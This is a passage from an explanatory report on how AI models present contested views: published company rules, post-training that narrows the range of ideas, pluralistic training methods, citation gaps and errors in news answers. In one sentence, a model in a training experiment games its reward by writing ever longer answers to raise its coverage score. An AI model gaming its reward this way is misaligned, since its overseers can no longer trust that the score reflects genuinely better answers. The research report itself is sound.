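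Both companies reply that they publish their rules. Anthropic argues that publication lets people tell intended behaviour from mistakes. Publication also made the *SpecEval* audit possible and lets critics compare versions. However, OpenAI warns that the public Model Spec may not include every detail, and xAI left important lines out of the instructions it published for Grok. Publication also doesn't give readers a say in the rules. Mowshowitz notes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic has not specified who must approve changes to the constitution. OpenAI has published eight versions of the Model Spec since May 2024, two of them within about ten weeks in 2026, according to 日本時事新聞.

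Another reply is that users can change the defaults, for example by asking for a socialist or libertarian answer instead of a balanced one. This respects people's choices, but most people probably never do it, so they still get the company's default. Those who do ask for a viewpoint may ask for the one they already hold.

Both companies have also asked the public what rules their models should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles, then trained a model on the result. Only about half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's constitution, and the public put more emphasis on objectivity. In 2025 OpenAI compared the Model Spec with the views of about 1,000 people from several countries and made some changes. Constantin reports that OpenAI has now asked people where they disagree with the 2026 version.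 In each case the company chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt, and even with a perfectly representative survey, the rules the majority prefers would still apply to everyone.

People who dislike a company's rules can also switch to a competitor. OpenAI relies on a similar argument when it gives developers wide freedom to restrict their users, because it expects developers who go too far to be "less competitive in an open market". Innis replied to Holmes that this kind of market can have monopolies too. Switching between OpenAI and Anthropic would not help someone who objects to a model withholding its opinion on political questions, because both companies have chosen that default.

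## Sourcing and diversity as design choices

OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to present several views on contested questions, but this helps only if the models produce a wide range of ideas. Researchers most often blame post-training for narrowing that range. If they are right, developers could widen it by changing how they train their models, without collecting new text.

### The climate solutions that models stop mentioning

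In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) examined which ideas become rarer after post-training. They compared the base model (the version before post-training) with the post-trained version in each of eight open-weight model families, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They wrote 64 versions of one request and gave each to every model 50 times. One version asked the model to describe, in a sentence, the most promising concrete solution to the climate crisis. GPT-5 mini picked out the key terms in the answers, and the researchers grouped these, partly by hand, into 48 topics.

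Post-trained models mentioned renewable energy and energy efficiency far more often than base models did. They were less likely to mention collective action and other political approaches, nuclear energy, or "alternative economic systems", a category that included both basic income and green finance.

Peter and colleagues write that renewable energy was about 44.7 times more likely to appear in a large post-trained model's answers than in a small base model's. That figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the change in frequency. If renewable energy appeared in 10% of the base model's answers, its odds would be 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 44.7 gives about 5 to 1, or 83% of answers, roughly eight times as many.

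Peter and colleagues conclude that the models favour technical fixes over social and political change, and worry that this could limit what the public and officials consider possible. But part of the shift may come from the wording of the prompts. The researchers always asked for a "concrete" solution in a single sentence, which would encourage a model that follows instructions well to pick solar power over systemic change. They also worded the prompt differently for base models.

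The results of a second test, on poverty and homelessness, also do not fit a simple preference for technical fixes. Post-trained models mentioned landlord reform and pension reform less often than base models did, but mentioned universal basic income, a major political change, much more often.

Four models from large companies, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano, mostly followed the same pattern on climate. But nuclear energy appeared much more often in their output than in that of the other post-trained models, so a topic that one developer's training suppresses may still appear after another's.

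Peter and colleagues also tried two remedies. In one, they gave the four company models a brainstorming prompt. Each model listed 15 ideas, revised them to be bolder and more distinct, and then answered the original request in one sentence, which was the only part counted in the results. Renewable energy appeared somewhat less often, but political approaches and alternative economic systems remained very rare, and clean transport became rarer. In one example, the list included low-carbon cement, apparently because the model had taken "concrete" to mean the building material, so some of the added variety may have come from a misunderstanding.

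The other remedy was ClimateGPT, a model trained specifically to answer climate questions. Its mix of topics was the closest to that of the base models but still differed, especially on alternative economic systems. Peter and colleagues take this as support for using many specialized models instead of a few general ones. Since they tested only one specialized model, the result may be due more to how it was trained than to its specialization.

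### Why raters prefer familiar answers

Post-training may narrow answers because raters prefer familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites research in which raters tended to prefer replies that a base model was already likely to produce, even when the alternatives were equally correct. A model trained on these ratings becomes more conventional. Collecting more ratings does not solve the problem, because new raters have the same preference.

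A post-trained model may still be able to describe the variety that its answers lack. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts where every option should have come up equally often. More than 94% of replies gave the same option.

Raising the temperature would not have fixed this. In some cases the gap between the model's scores for two options was more than 14 on a logarithmic scale, which made one option over a million times as likely as the other. A temperature of 2 would halve a gap of 14 to 7, but the likelier option would still be about 1,100 times as likely as the other. This may help explain why Kirsten and colleagues kept getting the same physicists when they raised the temperature.

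A method called Verbalized Sampling uses the model's ability to describe several possible answers and estimate their probabilities. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. A program then picks one at random, choosing a joke with a stated probability of 0.35 about 35% of the time. A company can do this without retraining the model. But the model makes up the probabilities, and they may not match how often people would tell each joke.

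Further training does not have to make answers less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* found that some models' output was more varied than the human text it was supposed to match, and that training on examples could bring variety closer to the target, whether it started too high or too low.

### Three meanings of pluralism

Developers who want a model to reflect people's disagreements have to decide what that means. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three possible goals. Suppose half of a city's residents want more car-free streets, 30% want them with exemptions, and 20% want no change.

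- Overton pluralism: a single reply covers all the reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.
- Distributional pluralism: the model's replies match the spread of opinion in a population. It recommends more car-free streets half the time, exemptions 30% of the time, and no change 20% of the time.
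- Steerable pluralism: the user chooses a perspective, such as putting people with limited mobility first, and the model answers from it.

Only Overton pluralism ensures that each reader sees the disagreement. With distributional pluralism, the city as a whole gets all three answers, but a resident who asks once gets only one.

### Training a model to cover several views

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to give several perspectives without being asked. They used a collection of social situations, each with a list of at least five views. The model wrote its own list of views and then a summary for the user. A program matched the model's views to those in the collection, using each view only once so that five versions of the same opinion did not count as five. The model received up to 1.5 points for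 covering the listed views, 0.3 for keeping its own views distinct, and 0.2 for following the format.

The best of these models, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 47.2 out of 100 for coverage on new situations from the same collection. GPT-5.4 scored 39.2, even though its prompt asked for several perspectives. But GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher on a separate benchmark, 0.441 to 0.428.

The points for distinct views also kept replies from growing. When Fu and colleagues removed them, the model wrote longer and longer answers to raise its coverage score. But when they made these points worth as much as coverage, a smaller model's average coverage score fell from 54.6 to 43.7 on situations with five listed views.

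A weakness of this training is that the models learned to reproduce a range of views that ChatGPT had written and people had then checked. If ChatGPT left out a view that is common in Kashmir, for example, a model could leave it out too and still get a perfect score.

*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models covering more of people's views tended to score lower on political neutrality, though the correlation was moderate. A company that trains a model to sound balanced may therefore get bland answers that omit much of the disagreement.

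### Matching the spread of opinion

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tried an alternative to ordinary post-training on base versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen. They gave each model a task description followed by a series of answers in random order, such as one person's survey answers or repeated draws from a set of numbers, and trained it to predict each answer. The model could not predict exactly which answer would come next, so it did best by giving each possible answer a realistic probability.

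They then compared the models' probabilities with people's answers to an international opinion survey. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match, Gemma scored 0.270 after ordinary post-training, 0.094 as a base model, and 0.077 with Spectrum Tuning. Most of the ordinary version's mismatch therefore came from post-training, while Spectrum Tuning slightly improved on the base model.

Spectrum Tuning also made answers more varied. The researchers gave Gemma 22 tasks with many valid answers and collected 100 replies to each. Given only a description of the task, the ordinary post-trained version produced an average of 6.2 different valid answers, while the Spectrum-Tuned version produced 40.5.

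The varied models also generally did worse than ordinary post-trained models on tests of general ability, and they often ignored instructions such as a request to answer in five words. Sorensen and colleagues suggest combining the two types of model. A company could, for example, use the varied model to suggest ideas and its ordinary model to check them.

Matching a whole population can also hide mistakes about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example with two groups of equal size. In one group 80% of people choose option A, and in the other 20% do. A model that reverses the two groups matches the overall 50–50 split exactly but misrepresents both groups.

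Few studies that measure coverage of views check for this kind of mistake. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed research up to mid-October 2026 and found 29 papers that stated a pluralistic goal and specified whose opinions served as the standard. Only four tested Overton pluralism, and all four took a general population as the standard rather than a particular country or group.

### Steering a model toward a viewpoint

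Ordinary post-training can make models harder to steer. Sorensen and colleagues tested whether models could use examples to adapt to a particular task or person, for example by predicting someone's next survey answer from earlier ones. Post-training significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and improved it in only seven. A user who wants an unfamiliar perspective may therefore keep getting the model's usual one.

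Telling a model to play different people can widen the range of topics it covers. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared book reviews by people with reviews that models wrote while playing various readers. Gemini 2.5 covered 98% of the topics that the human reviewers raised, and assigning roles covered more topics than randomly varying word choice did. But the models covered considerably fewer of the reviewers' overall perspectives. For example, a model can mention a novel's ending without giving a disappointed reader's reasons for disliking it.

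Personalization is a form of steering that doesn't need a new request each time, and it could divide the public. Suppose half of a chatbot's users support a wealth tax and half oppose it. One version gives everyone the arguments for and against, while another gives each user only the arguments they already accept. Both versions present the two sides equally often, so a company that measured all its answers together would find the two versions equally diverse. But users of the personalized version never see the other side, and the company would have to measure what each user sees over time to detect this.

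### Pages visited and pages cited

Links to sources can lead readers to views that the answer leaves out. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the pages models use with the pages they cite. Their data were 13,929 answers from March and April 2025, collected by LMArena, a site where users compare two models' answers to the same question. For each answer, they subtracted the number of pages cited from the number of relevant pages in the model's search log, and called the difference the attribution gap.

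| | OpenAI's GPT-4o | Google's Gemini | Perplexity's Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median pages in the search log | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Answers with no citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |
| Answers with no recorded page visit | 24% | 34% | 2% |

After accounting for the subject and length of the answer, Strauss and colleagues estimated that Gemini and Sonar each left about three relevant pages uncited on a typical question about current affairs or facts. GPT-4o appeared to leave out almost none, but its log may have listed only a selection of the pages it visited. About 7% of its citations were to pages missing from the log.

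Strauss and colleagues call uncited use of web pages "exploitation". The word is too strong for some of these cases, since a page can be relevant without adding anything to the answer. They also treated every page in the logs as relevant and did not test whether the cited pages supported the text. The answers came through the companies' APIs, so people using the ordinary apps may have seen different links.

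Comparing versions of the same product is more useful, because it suggests that companies can easily do better. When two models answered the same question, every ten extra pages a model visited added between 1.9 citations in the worst version and 4.5 in the best. Versions from the same company differed more from each other than the company averages did. Perplexity's reasoning versions, for example, added more than twice as many citations per extra page as some of its other versions.

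### Errors in answers about news

A citation is useful only if it leads to the right source. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested this with the BBC in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Public media organizations in 18 countries, 22 in all, put news questions, such as whether Donald Trump could run for a third term, to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. According to the German broadcaster DW (2025), journalists judged the answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

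DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that journalists reviewed more than 3,000 answers from AI assistants and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attribution, appeared in 31% of the answers, and major inaccuracies appeared in 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, mostly because of its sourcing.

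The results were slightly better than in a BBC study eight months earlier, which had found significant problems in more than half of the answers. But the new study included many more organizations and languages, so the difference does not reflect only improvement in the assistants. Companies have replaced these models since October 2025, so current error rates could be quite different.

Poor sourcing makes other errors harder to correct. If an answer misreports a court ruling and links to the newspaper article it used, a reader can compare the two and see whether the newspaper or the AI made the mistake. Without the right link, the reader doesn't know whom to ask for a correction.

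Few people check citations, however, as the Pew data on AI Overviews showed. Citations may even make readers less careful. In a 2025 experiment, Ding and colleagues showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some of them chosen at random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, but those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Links can therefore help someone who wants to investigate, but they can also make an answer seem more reliable than it is.

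### When more views make an answer worse

Presenting several views can mislead people when the evidence strongly favours one of them, a problem researchers call false balance. For example, an answer that gives equal space to climate scientists and to people who deny that the planet is warming suggests that the experts are divided when they are not.

In their 2024 paper, Sorensen and colleagues tried to avoid this by separating correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can conclusively verify it or the overwhelming majority of people agree with it. It is reasonable if some inconclusive evidence supports it or a significant part of the population agrees with it. But a developer who relied only on public support could treat a popular myth about vaccines as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues allow further restrictions, such as safety rules, which leaves the developer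 to decide what to exclude.

They also suggest that a model could state how much support each view has, though they note that models at the time were bad at expressing certainty. An answer about climate change could then state that human activity is causing the warming, and present carbon taxes and nuclear power as policies that people reasonably disagree about. This would keep the variety that Peter and colleagues want without presenting the cause of the warming as unsettled.

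Distributional pluralism is riskier for factual questions. If 20% of people believe a false claim, a model that matches public opinion exactly will state the claim to about one user in five. That may be useful to a researcher simulating a survey, but not to a person who wants the correct answer.

Kirsten and colleagues offer a more practical way to decide when variety is useful. There is one complete list of the 2025 Nobel Prize winners, so a model asked for it should give that list. "Which continent is the most diverse?" has several possible answers, depending on whether the user means languages, species or something else, and a good reply can explain the difference. A request for a poem has unlimited valid answers, but the user may want only one good poem, so the model need not give several each time.

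Explaining several reasonable views also takes space, and readers may stop before the last one. Companies may worry that customers will prefer a short, confident reply. Fu and colleagues found some evidence against this trade-off. When GPT-5.4 graded replies for qualities such as helpfulness and clarity, their best model averaged 4.73, compared with 4.58 for GPT-5.4's own replies. The trained models' replies were also shorter than those of models that were only asked to give several perspectives. However, customers may not prefer the replies that GPT-5.4 graded highly.

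### Who can make the changes

When a company keeps its model's parameters private, only that company can change the model's post-training. It usually also restricts access to the base model, so outsiders cannot start again from the version that gives more varied answers. Open-weight models give outsiders that chance. University researchers did the training for both *Spectrum Tuning* and Fu and colleagues' study, using models with at most 14 billion parameters. However, someone still has to persuade people to use the resulting models.

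Businesses that build products on another company's model can adjust its tone, but they can also add Verbalized Sampling, retrieve pages from a wider range of sites, and show the model's sources next to the relevant sentence. They may have a commercial reason to do so. Strauss and colleagues point out that customers in law, medicine and finance increasingly need to know where an answer came from, and may pay more for a product that provides this information.

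Regulators could require companies to keep a standard record of each search. Strauss and colleagues propose that it include an identifier and a relevance score for every page the model retrieved. An auditor could then compare the pages the model used with those it cited, and publishers could use the same record to ask for payment. The EBU and BBC have called on AI developers to publish their error rates regularly, by language and market. Regulators could make this compulsory.

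Rules about sourcing are safer than rules about which opinions an answer must include. If a government decided which views were reasonable, it could use that power to exclude its critics, as the Chinese government already does through its content rules. Disclosure rules also give a government some influence, but they leave the choice of views to others.

Users can get more variety immediately by asking for the strongest objection to an answer or by trying another engine. In Tannenbaum's small test of questions about marketing software, four engines together cited an average of 2.4 times as many pages as the single engine that cited the most. But comparing four answers takes time, and people who chose an answer engine to avoid reading several pages are unlikely to do it often.
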